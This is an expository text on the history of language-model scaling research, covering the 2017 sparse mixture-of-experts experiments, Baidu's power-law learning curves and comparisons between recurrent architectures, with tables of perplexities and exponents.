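The load figures suggest that the unbalanced model did worse because it relied on a small share of its experts. Its busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, which, with 4 of 256 experts running for each word, meant it processed more than a quarter of all words. The loads were about as uneven as if 25 experts had split all the words equally and the rest had processed none. A properly balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, almost exactly the same as the unbalanced one with 256. With both penalties at a weight of 0.1, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average.

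### Keeping the hardware busy

Sparse experts add few multiplications, but a GPU is only efficient if it can apply the same weights to many inputs at once. Otherwise, most of its time goes to loading weights. If a batch contains b words and each uses k of n experts, an expert gets kb/n words on average, and this number shrinks as experts are added. Shazeer's team called this the shrinking batch problem.

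The researchers used two methods to give each expert a larger batch. Usually, each GPU in a cluster holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. Here, each GPU had its own copy of the LSTM layers, but the whole cluster shared a single copy of each expert, which received the relevant words from every GPU. If each GPU processes b words and each word goes to k of the n experts, using d GPUs raises an expert's share from about kb/n words to kbd/n. The researchers also placed the experts after the first LSTM, so that once it had finished with a stretch of text, the experts could process every position in it together. They suspected that the layer might be even more powerful inside the recurrent step, but putting it there would have prevented this parallel processing.

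In the benchmark runs, each batch held about 300,000 words spread over 16 GPUs. With 4,096 experts shared across the GPUs, each expert got about 290 words per step, rather than the 18 it would have got without sharing.

Sending words to experts on other machines uses network capacity, which is much scarcer than computing power. For each word, 512 numbers travel to an expert and 512 come back, and the expert does about a million multiplications in between. The ratio of arithmetic to traffic equals the size of the expert's hidden layer, so the researchers could raise it just by making that layer wider.

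The GPUs still performed fewer operations per second with sparse models than with dense ones, in which every weight is active. Dense baselines on the benchmark ran at 1.07 to 1.29 trillion operations per second on each GPU, while most of the sparse models with similar computation per word ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion. Computation per word therefore somewhat understates the GPU time that sparse models need compared with dense ones.

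### More experts at the same computation

In the main experiment on the benchmark, the team fixed computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, excluding the output layer. About half of these were in the two LSTM layers and half in the four active experts. The team varied only the number of experts to choose from.

With 4 experts, all of them always active, perplexity after ten passes through the training data was 45.0, about the same as for dense networks with the same computation budget. It fell to 39.7 with 32 experts, 35.7 with 256 and 34.1 with 4,096. The 4,096-expert model has over 500 times as many core parameters as the 4-expert model, and its loss is 0.28 nats lower for about the same computation. It also slightly beat the best LSTM of 2016, which had reached 34.7 after ten passes, while using 6% of the computation per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 GPUs,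 compared with 59 hours on 32 GPUs for the LSTM.

Adding storage alone therefore helped a good deal, but less than adding storage and computation together. From 4 experts to 32, each doubling of the number of experts lowered the loss by about 0.04 nats. Doubling the core of the small LSTMs in 2016, which doubles both storage and computation, had lowered it by about 0.1. The best LSTM also beat the model with 256 experts, 34.7 to 35.7, with only 151 million core parameters against 273 million. Roller and colleagues found the same in transformers. On the Reddit data, a dense network with 755 million parameters scored 22.8, better than the 23.2 of a sparse network the same size. But the sparse network did no more computation than a dense one with 222 million parameters, which scored 25.0. A parameter used on every word helps more than one used occasionally, but it requires far more computation.

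More computation still helped when models already had billions of parameters. The team trained two further models with about the same 4.3 billion core parameters as the largest one above, but with wider LSTMs and fewer, larger experts. Perplexity fell from 34.1 to 31.3 as computation rose from 8.9 to 33.8 million operations per timestep, and to 28.0 at 142.7 million. That is an improvement of about 0.05 nats per doubling of computation. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of computation, because word vectors also doubled in length and the best dropout rate rose.

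The sparse model that uses the most computation per word is the fairest to compare with the best LSTM of 2016, since both use roughly the same amount. After ten passes through the training data, the sparse model reached a perplexity of 28.0 and the LSTM 34.7, a difference of 0.21 nats. The sparse model took 47 hours on the same number of GPUs, and its 28.0 also beats the LSTM's final perplexity of 30.6. This is strong evidence that extra parameters can improve a model even when computation per word stays about the same.

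But the returns from adding experts fell off steeply. Going from 256 experts to 1,024 lowered the loss by 0.040 nats, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered it by only 0.015. (The 256-expert model here is the two-stage version, which scored 36.0.) The last gain isn't much larger than the differences between near-identical models. From the benchmark alone, a reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that capacity stops being useful at a few billion parameters.

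### The same experiment with a hundred times the text

Shazeer's team suspected that the benchmark was too small. They built a similar collection of shuffled sentences from Google's internal news archive, about 100 billion words, and repeated the experiment with up to 131,072 experts. The computation per word was again about 8 million operations, rising to 9.7 million in the largest model because it had more experts to score. They trained each model on one pass through the text.

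| Experts | Core parameters | Benchmark, ten passes | Large corpus, 10 billion words | Large corpus, 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (four LSTM layers) | 8.4 million | 46.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 256 (two-stage) | 273 million | 36.0 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 34.6 | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 17 billion | | 38.2 | 29.7 |
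| 65,536 | 69 billion | | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 138 billion | | 39.8 | 29.2 |

Perplexities on the two corpora aren't comparable. The total parameter counts imply that the large corpus had a vocabulary of only about 100,000 words, roughly an eighth of the benchmark's, which makes prediction easier. Readers can still compare how much the loss falls with each fourfold increase in the number of experts. The step from 32 to 256 experts is eightfold, so its entry is scaled down to a fourfold step.

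| Experts | Benchmark, ten passes | Large corpus, 10 billion words | Large corpus, 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 256 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 256 to 1,024 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 4,096 to 16,384 | | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| 16,384 to 65,536 | | 0.000 | 0.027 |

On the benchmark, going from 1,024 to 4,096 experts gained 0.015 nats. With 100 billion words, the same step gained almost four times as much, and the step to 65,536 experts still gained 0.027 nats. The gains shrink in every column as experts are added, but they shrink later with more text. Between the last two columns, the amount of text increases tenfold, and the number of experts at which the gain falls to the same level increases a little over fourfold.

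Two comparisons support this result. The first is between the benchmark and the middle column, where training was of similar length: ten passes through the benchmark come to about 8.3 billion words, against 10 billion in the middle column. Adding experts helped more on fresh text than on repeated text at every step, although the benchmark and the large corpus also differ in vocabulary, in batch size (300,000 words against 2.5 million) and perhaps in how varied the text is. The second comparison, between the last two columns, avoids those differences because it uses the same models on the same corpus, but those columns differ in how long the models trained as well as in how much text they covered. Neither comparison is conclusive alone, but they agree despite having different weaknesses, so I would put this among the firmer results of the period.

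The table also shows the reverse effect, that large models get more out of extra text. Between 10 and 100 billion words, the LSTM baseline improved by 0.15 nats, the model with 4,096 experts by 0.23 and the one with 65,536 by 0.28. The team's 5-gram model makes the same point from an odd angle. It stores counts, so its size grows with the text, and it improved by 0.39 nats, from 67.1 to 45.3. That was enough to overtake the small LSTM, which had no room left for what the extra text had to offer. (The 5-gram model trained on slightly more text than the networks did.)

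Later work by Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested the effect of repetition directly. They trained dense and sparse transformers on the same total number of words while shrinking the pool of distinct text, so that it was repeated more often. The sparse models were better on fresh text and stayed ahead up to 16 repetitions, but the dense models had overtaken them by 32. In the smallest models, the harm from repetition became noticeable at 4 repetitions with sparse experts and at 8 without. This harm depended on total parameters, including the inactive ones. The researchers also found that the gating settles early in training, so each expert is trained repeatedly on the same small share of the text, and they suspect that this worsens overfitting.

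Ten passes through the benchmark fall within the range where sparse experts still have an advantage but have begun to lose some of it. Jha and colleagues also found that strong dropout restores much of that advantage. In the 2017 experiments, the best dropout rate on the benchmark rose from 0.1 with 256 experts to 0.2 with 1,024. Both facts fit the view that the small corpus limited the larger models.

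The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extended training from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language the same. Loss on the original languages rose, but it rose 83% less in a model with 32 experts than in a dense model.

### Why the largest model did worse

Doubling the number of experts from 65,536 to 131,072 raised perplexity from 28.9 to 29.2. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* suggests too much sparsity as a possible cause, but there are other possible explanations.

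One possible explanation is chance, since the difference is 0.010 nats, about the same as the gap between the one-stage and two-stage versions of the model with 256 experts. After 10 billion words, however, the largest model was behind by 0.041 nats, which is too much to attribute to chance.

That earlier deficit is also the best clue to the cause. The gap shrank by three quarters as training continued, as one would expect if the experts had not been trained enough. Each of the 131,072 experts had a million weights, but had processed only about 300,000 words after a tenth of the run and about 3 million by the end. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, the largest model would have caught up at around 200 billion words. Two measurements are too few to make that projection reliable, but they are evidence against a fixed limit on the number of useful experts.

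The training settings may have contributed too. The team used a batch of 2.5 million words for every model to keep them comparable, so each expert in the largest one got only about 76 words per step. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found that large sparse models do best with much bigger batches than dense ones, because each expert learns from only part of the batch. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) also found that the best settings depend on the share of experts that are active. Settings that suited 4,096 experts may therefore not have suited 131,072. But results were still improving at 65,536 experts, where each expert got only twice as many words, so small batches are unlikely to be the only cause.

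"Too much sparsity" is therefore right only in the sense that there were too many experts for this much text and this training schedule. Abnar, Shah and colleagues reached a similar view in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), from a much larger set of experiments. They found that, for a fixed amount of training computation, sparser models did better if their total size was also chosen optimally. Past that size, the model could not train on enough text to use its extra parameters.

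The largest model was also inefficient. It needed 128 GPUs to hold its parameters and used more than four times as much GPU time per word as the LSTM baseline. The model with 65,536 experts used a little under twice as much as the baseline. The first limit the team reached came as much from memory and network communication as from learning.

### Sparse experts since 2017

Sparse experts are now a standard part of large language models, built into transformers instead of LSTMs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, calls them the consensus approach. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. About 16 of its 896 experts are active at a time.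 It has 20 times as many parameters as the largest model of 2017, but uses roughly 10,000 times as many for each token. Recent scaling studies support increasing both numbers. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that, at fixed computation, the loss kept falling as they cut the active share of experts to 0.8%, the lowest they tried, though with diminishing benefit. The advantage over dense models grew with the amount of computation. The most extreme models of 2017 used a far smaller share, 4 of 65,536 experts, or 0.006%. One practical reason to stay well above that is the old shrinking-batch problem. As *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, once each expert gets too few tokens per step, the savings in arithmetic no longer make training faster.

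## Power-law learning curves in the Baidu study of 2017

Shazeer's team trained the same models on 10 billion and on 100 billion words and found that the larger ones gained more from the extra text, but two amounts of text are too few to show the shape of the relation between data and error. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which measured error at roughly every doubling of the data. The study covered language models, translation, image classification and speech recognition, and error fell along a power law in all four. For language models, the fall was very regular and very slow.

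### The power law and where it has to end

A learning curve plots error on unseen data against the amount of training data. Each point comes from a separately trained model, whereas a training curve follows one model through its training. Hestness and colleagues described their learning curves with the formula

ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and β is the exponent, a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives

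ln ε = ln α + β ln m

which is a straight line with slope β on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Multiplying the data by some factor always multiplies the error by the same amount, wherever one starts. With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data halves the error, whether that means going from a thousand examples to four thousand or from one billion to four billion.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, published later by three members of the team (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), gives the constants for word models as α = 13.0 and β = −0.066, with the loss in nats. With these constants, the formula can't hold for every amount of training text. It gives a loss of 13 nats for one word of training text, but a model that has learned nothing can achieve a loss of 9.2 by assigning equal probability to each of the 10,000 words in the study's vocabulary. As the training text grows, the formula's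 loss approaches zero, which would mean predicting every word of a news story with certainty.

Hestness and colleagues therefore divided a learning curve into three regions. In the small data region, the model has too little training data to do better than guessing. In the power-law region, each increase in data lowers the error along the straight line. In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens because some of what the model has to predict is random or mislabelled. The team saw the small data region clearly in image classification, where networks with fewer than about 25 training images per category did no better than chance. It saw the irreducible error region only on toy problems.

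### Theory and experiments before 2017

Theorists had predicted power laws for decades, but with much steeper exponents. The simplest case is a program that estimates a coin's chance of heads from repeated flips. For a fair coin, the average distance between the estimate and the true value is about 1/√(2πm) after m flips. Quadrupling the flips halves this error, from 0.040 after 100 flips to 0.020 after 400, so the exponent is −0.5.

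This exponent can depend on the error measure. When the coin program is scored by cross-entropy, its excess over the best possible loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so the exponent is −1. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, derive the same exponent for a table of word-pair probabilities learned by counting. Work in statistical mechanics from the early 1990s gave exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on the assumptions.

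Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that such results apply to models with a fixed, finite number of quantities to estimate. Hutter built a toy model that can produce any exponent, so slow learning is possible in principle. It is plausible for text, because larger collections keep adding names and phrases that the model has barely seen.

The closest earlier experiment was Banko and Brill's at Microsoft Research, published in 2001 as *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words such as *then* and *than*. Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they needed no human labelling and could train on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. Average accuracy over ten sets of words kept rising almost linearly with the logarithm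 of the corpus size, and none of the methods was close to a plateau at the corpus sizes then in common use. The amount of information each method stored also grew with the corpus.

Banko and Brill plotted accuracy and did not fit a power law, but for two pairs of words they list the accuracy at both a million and a billion words of text. The increase cut the error on *then* and *than* from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on *among* and *between* from 18.2% to 9.8%. A power law through the two end points would have an exponent of −0.16 for the first pair and −0.09 for the second. So there were signs in 2001 that learning from text goes much more slowly than an exponent of −0.5 would imply. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply from the following year, is consistent with this. It reports that for some words the estimated frequency did not settle even with a billion words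 of text.

### How the Baidu team measured its curves

The team began each experiment by shuffling a large dataset and cutting it into successively larger subsets, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole. It scored every model on one held-out validation set. For the smallest subset, the researchers trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger subset, they used the previous best model to guess a suitable range of sizes and searched again. In most cases they also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and they sometimes repeated runs with different random seeds.

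Each point on the curve is therefore the best result the team could get from that much data. A network of fixed size gives a different curve, because it eventually runs out of capacity. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. Williams and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2015, when their 2,048-unit language model gained little from text beyond 4 billion words.

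The word models were LSTMs similar to those of 2016, with two or four layers. They were trained on 0.1% to 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark, or from about 0.8 million words, fewer than in the Penn Treebank, to about 310 million. The team also trained recurrent highway networks, which pass each word through several sub-layers before moving on to the next word.

The first change was to cut the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words to save computation. A smaller vocabulary makes prediction easier, so the losses cannot be compared with the 2016 scores. It also makes the word tables about 80 times smaller for vectors of the same length, so the total parameter count reflects the size of the core much better than it did in 2016.

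The other change was to train without dropout. Networks that were too large for a subset therefore overfitted, which gave each subset a clear best size. These best sizes are for unregularised networks, and dropout might have changed them, since it had let Jozefowicz and colleagues benefit from much larger networks on the same text.

The character models were recurrent highway networks with a vocabulary of 98 symbols, trained on 0.01% to 4% of the benchmark. The whole study, across all four kinds of task, used about 50 years of GPU time, compared with less than two years for the best LSTM of 2016.

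### The exponents

For word models, the loss fell with an exponent of −0.0656, which the team reported as accurate to within 1%. With the constants published in 2019, the fitted line runs from 5.3 nats at the smallest subset to 3.6 at the largest, so 400 times as much text lowered the loss by about a third. For character models, the exponent was −0.0936 with plain stochastic gradient descent and −0.0954 with Adam, a more elaborate training algorithm. Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5% and hardly changed its slope. The team similarly claimed that a better architecture lowers the line without changing its slope.

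Every other task gave a steeper curve. The German-to-English translation models trained on up to 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the speech models on up to 11,940 hours of recordings. The image models trained on up to 800 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
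|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Earlier theory | | −0.5 | 68% | 4 times |

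The exponent depends on the measure as well as the task, so the table is not a ranking of how hard the tasks are. When the team scored the same image networks on whether the right category was among their top five guesses, the exponent went from −0.309 to −0.488. Language is at a particular disadvantage because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several ways, so even a perfect language model would have a substantial loss, while a perfect image classifier could get nearly every picture right. This unavoidable loss makes the percentage improvements in the first two rows look smaller.

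The best model size also followed a power law. For two-layer LSTMs, it grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69, so ten times the text called for about 4.9 times the parameters. The exponent was 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs, 0.78 for character models trained with plain gradient descent, 0.92 for character models trained with Adam, and 0.57 for image networks. The researchers had expected values between 0.5 and 1. With an exponent above 1, a network would eventually need more parameters than there are words in its training text, and *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* notes that one could then simply store the dataset.

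On the Baidu curve, the best model size grew 4.9-fold when the amount of text grew tenfold. The mixture-of-experts results of the same year give this figure some support. In that study, ten times the text multiplied the number of experts at which returns fell to a given level by a little over four. The agreement is only rough, because the two studies measured different things in very different networks, but in both the useful size of a model grew more slowly than the amount of text.

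### Ten times the text, or 39,000 times

Suppose a word-level language model has a loss of 4.0 nats, which is a perplexity of 55. Under the power law, training a suitably larger network on ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.0656, or 0.86. This brings the loss to 3.44 nats and the perplexity to 31. Another tenfold increase in text, with the network enlarged again, brings them to 2.96 nats and 19.

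This was a large improvement by the standards of the time. The single-model record of 2016 had also cut the loss by 14%, but with a new architecture, a new training method and a great deal of hardware. According to the Baidu curve, a team could get a cut of that size without new ideas by collecting ten times as much text and training a network about five times as large. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in architecture often depends on "unreliable epiphany". They presented data and computation as a lower-risk route because the gain could be estimated in advance. In many real settings, they wrote, scaling up both is "likely to predictably improve the model's accuracy".

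Training on ten times the text with 4.9 times the parameters takes about 49 times the computation, if the number of passes through the text stays the same. Halving the loss from 4.0 to 2.0 nats would take 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000, times as much text. With classical theory's exponent of −0.5, it would take only four times as much. Baidu Research acknowledged in its announcement of the study, which ETF Trends republished, that real models learn "more slowly than suggested by theory". According to the paper, the small exponents for language mean that models "will require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

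Both readings are correct, and which one matters more depends on how much text and computation cost. In speech recognition, even a tenfold increase in training data is expensive because people have to transcribe it. Text for a language model needs no labels, and in 2017 there was far more of it than anyone had trained on.

Small exponents also make the multipliers very sensitive to error. Halving the loss takes about 36,000 times the data if the exponent is −0.066 instead of −0.0656, and 20,000 times if it is −0.070. A 1% error in the exponent changes the multiplier by about 11%. The 14% gain from ten times the data barely changes with these exponents, so it is a much safer number to quote.

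### What the fits leave open

The language fits have no term for irreducible error. A formula that allowed for it would be

ε(m) = E + B m^−b

where E is the floor and b describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. Leaving E out makes the exponent look smaller than b, and Barkeshli and colleagues found in later experiments that the difference can easily exceed a factor of two.

The straightness of the Baidu study's word-model line is decent evidence against a high floor on the loss, but little evidence for or against a low one. The fitted losses at the two ends of the range are 5.3 and 3.6 nats. A curve between them with a floor of 1.5 nats has b = 0.10, about 50% larger than the straight line's 0.066, yet it is only 1% below the line in the middle of the range. That gap would be hard to notice among networks that were each chosen by a search. With a floor of 2.5 nats, b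 would be 0.16 and the gap would be 2.7%, which should be visible.

In the largest runs, word models began to drift above the power-law line at 10% of the benchmark data and character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, searched harder, and found that larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. After that, the word models ended up "at or just above" the trend. This improvement is good evidence that difficulty in training caused most of the drift. But a floor on the error would also bend the curve upward, and the study doesn't show what caused the rest.

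The largest runs were tuned more than the smaller ones. Their losses are still ones the networks can reach, but if the smaller runs would also have improved with more tuning, the true slope is a little shallower than the published one. Without the extra tuning, the power law held over a hundredfold range of text for words and about a two-hundredfold range for characters.

A third limit is that data and model size grew together along the curve, because the team chose a new model size for each subset, so the exponent does not separate their effects. In the translation experiments, the team fitted a power law plus a constant for networks of fixed size and got exponents of −0.36 with 17 million parameters and −0.30 with 48 million. The curve through the best model at each data size, fitted without a constant, gave −0.128. Barkeshli and colleagues likewise report a data exponent of about −0.5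 for small transformers of fixed size trained on web text. This doesn't contradict the Baidu figure, because for a fixed network the constant also includes the error from everything the network is too small to learn, and the exponent only describes how quickly the network approaches its own limit. Later work, such as *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), fitted error as a joint function of model size and data size, which is needed to predict the effect of changing one without the other.

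Evidence since 2021 favours power laws, but it supports the Baidu result only indirectly because it comes from transformers. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, said it was premature to conclude that deep networks follow a power law, because exponential curves remained possible and several other formulas fitted about as well. Barkeshli and colleagues later fitted a power law and an exponential, each with a constant, to transformers' loss as a function of data. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller.

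Hestness and colleagues had no explanation for the size of their exponents and asked theorists for one. The first theory to predict such an exponent from measurements of real text came nine years later, from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. Suppose the correlation at distance n shrinks as n^−c. A sample of P words contains random noise of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker correlation, so a model can only learn to use context up to a distance of about P^(1/2c). Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next word, above its eventual floor, shrinks as n^−g when the usable context gets longer. Putting the two together, the loss above the floor falls as

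P^(−g/2c)

The square root from the coin-flipping example still applies, but it limits how much earlier text the model can use, and using more of it brings ever smaller gains.

The predicted slopes closely matched those of transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and on a set of machine-written stories. It is less certain that the theory accounts for the 2017 exponents, because the benchmark's sentences were shuffled, so context stops being useful after a few dozen words however much text a model has seen. Barkeshli and colleagues also showed that power-law learning curves can arise without power laws in the data. They trained transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of points, where correlations decay exponentially, and the loss still followed a power law.

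### A power law in the 2016 results

Jozefowicz and colleagues called the size of the LSTM layer "a very important factor" in 2016 but fitted no curve to their scores. The core parameter counts published a year later make it possible to fit one. The table uses the three small LSTMs and the two-layer network with ordinary word inputs.

| Core parameters | Loss in nats | Cut in loss per doubling | Best-fitting power law |
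|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 3.99 | | 3.98 |
| 4.7 million | 3.88 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| 9.4 million | 3.78 | 2.5% | 3.78 |
| 151 million | 3.42 | 2.4% | 3.42 |

The exponent is −0.037, so ten times the core parameters would cut the loss by about 8%. No point is more than about 0.01 nats from the line, which is as close as two training runs of the same network came to each other. A line through the three small networks alone would have predicted a perplexity of about 29 for the large one, which scored 30.6.

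This calculation was made in hindsight, using four networks that were not trained for this purpose. The largest also differs from the others in depth, word vectors, dropout and training time. Dropout matters most. Replacing the largest network with the 8,192-unit LSTM trained without dropout changes the exponent between the last two rows from −0.036 to −0.014. The neat line therefore depends on the researchers having found the right regularisation for their largest model.

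The exponent also measures something different from Baidu's. All four networks trained on the same 0.8 billion words, so −0.04 describes the improvement from enlarging the network alone. Baidu's −0.066 describes the improvement from adding text and enlarging the network to match.

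## Whether a better architecture changes the rate of improvement

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu believed that a better architecture did not change the rate at which models improve with more data. In their results, a better network or training algorithm lowered the whole learning curve without changing its slope, so the same proportional increase in text brought the same percentage improvement with any design. The exponents they measured would be a poor guide to future models if the slope changed with each new architecture. Later comparisons support a constant slope for similar designs, but probably not for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

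### A lower curve and a steeper curve

An invented example shows why the slope matters. Suppose an old design has a loss of 4.00 nats on some starting amount of text and an exponent of −0.066, close to the Baidu value for word-level language models. One new design has a loss 5% lower at every amount of text. Another has the same loss as the old design on the starting amount but an exponent of −0.080.

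| Amount of text | Loss, old design | Loss, lower curve | Loss, steeper curve | Extra text the old design needs to match the lower curve | Extra text it needs to match the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 2.2 times | none |
| 10 times | 3.44 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 2.95 | 2.80 | 2.77 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.2 times | 4.3 times |

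The design with the lower curve reduces the text needed to match the baseline by a factor of 2.2 at every scale. The design with the steeper curve saves no text at the starting amount, overtakes the lower curve at about 39 times that amount, and saves a factor of 19 after a millionfold increase. A team that compared the three designs only at the starting amount would see no reason to switch to the steeper one.

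Hestness and colleagues suggested that teams could search for good architectures on small datasets and then scale up the best one, provided that the small dataset was already large enough to be in the power-law region. This advice depends on the curves being parallel. They also thought that a steeper curve would be immensely valuable, especially for language, where the exponents were so small, but they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

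### The parallel curves of 2017

The exponent of −0.0656 for word models describes three designs: two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs, and recurrent highway networks with five sub-layers per word. Their exponents agreed to within about 1%. Over the study's 400-fold range in the amount of text, a difference that small changes the loss by less than 1%, whereas an exponent of −0.080 instead of −0.066 would change it by almost 9%. The experiment was therefore precise enough to detect a much steeper curve from any of these designs.

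None of the variants was much better than the others. Going from two layers to four raised the loss by about 1.5%, so the model would need about 25% more text to make up the difference. The largest change among the language models came from the training algorithm Adam, which lowered the loss of character models by 5%, equivalent to training on 1.7 times as much text.

Curves that are parallel when plotted against text may not be parallel when plotted against computation. The best networks trained with Adam had 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with plain gradient descent, and their size also grew faster with the amount of text. If the number of passes stays fixed, computation grows as text times parameters, so dividing each exponent by one plus the exponent for model size gives the exponent for computation. This is about −0.050 with Adam and −0.053 without, so Adam's curve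 is very slightly steeper against text but shallower against computation. For LSTMs, the exponent is −0.039 with two layers and −0.037 with four. These differences are small, but later studies usually measured loss against computation.

The study's widest contrast between architectures was in speech recognition. The team compared Deep Speech 2, Baidu's own system, which combines convolutions with LSTM layers, with a network that uses attention. Attention lets the part of the network that writes the transcript draw on different moments of the recording. Error fell with more data in both models with an exponent of −0.299, to within 0.7%. On the largest datasets, though, the error of Deep Speech 2 drifted above its trend line, and the attention model was easier to train. The team treated the drift as a training problem, but in practice the attention model improved faster with that much data.

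Even these two systems shared most of their design, because both processed the audio with bidirectional LSTM layers. The LSTMs and recurrent highway networks were even more alike, since both carry a gated state of fixed size from one word to the next. The team tested only one architecture in translation and only one family of architectures in image classification. The evidence for equal slopes therefore came entirely from comparisons between recurrent networks. The team wrote in the paper's abstract that model improvements do "not appear" to affect the exponent, and in the discussion that they "might not". Such a narrow set of designs cannot support a much stronger claim.

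### Equal capacity and equal tuning

Two other studies from the period gave independent reasons to doubt that the choice of recurrent design mattered much. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016), from Google Brain, measured how much information six designs could store in their parameters. The designs included plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

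They gave each network random inputs, each paired with a random label of 0 or 1, and trained it to reproduce the labels. There is no pattern to find, so the network can only memorise. If it learns b pairs and gets a fraction p of them right, the information it has stored, in bits, is

b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

With 1,000 pairs, a network that scores 100% has stored 1,000 bits, one that scores 90% has stored 531 bits, and one that scores 50%, the same as guessing, has stored none. An automatic tuner chose the number of pairs and the training settings to maximize the information each network stored.

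All six designs that Collins and colleagues tested stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average, across several orders of magnitude in size. Plain recurrent networks stored slightly more than LSTMs. At equal parameter counts, the designs were also almost equally good at predicting the next character in 100 million characters of Wikipedia text. Gated networks looked better only in comparisons at equal numbers of units, because an LSTM has about four times as many weights per unit as a plain recurrent network.

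Gated networks were much easier to train. On difficult tasks, such as adding numbers written out as characters, tuning was still improving the results of plain networks after more than 2,400 runs. When eight-layer networks were trained with randomly chosen settings, training broke down in 19% of attempts with plain networks and 4% with LSTMs. Most researchers cannot do thousands of runs, so the LSTM had a practical advantage even if its capacity was no greater.

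*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), from DeepMind and Oxford, tested whether newer designs still beat LSTMs after equally thorough tuning. It compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks and with NAS, a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Each network had a fixed number of parameters, and a tuner set the learning rate, the strength of several kinds of dropout, and the division of parameters between word vectors and recurrent layers. One tuning run took about 1,500 trials. The table gives test perplexities for the best depth at each size. WikiText-2 is a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank.

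| Dataset and parameters | LSTM | Recurrent highway network | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 10 million | 59.6 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Penn Treebank, 24 million | 58.3 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| WikiText-2, 10 million | 69.1 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| WikiText-2, 24 million | 65.9 | 75.6 | 69.8 |

The LSTM did best in every row. In 2014, Zaremba and colleagues had reached a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank with an LSTM that also had 24 million parameters. The improvement to 58.3, or 0.30 nats, came from better dropout, sharing word vectors between the input and output layers, and tuning. It is more than four times the gap between the tuned LSTM and the tuned recurrent highway network. The earlier reports that newer designs beat the LSTM had therefore mostly compared well-trained new networks with poorly trained LSTMs.

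Melis and colleagues called the three designs closely matched on all their datasets. That fits a third test, on characters from Wikipedia, where the LSTM and the recurrent highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character and NAS scored 1.33. It fits WikiText-2 less well, where the recurrent highway network was 0.14 nats behind, more than an LSTM gained from doubling its core in 2016.

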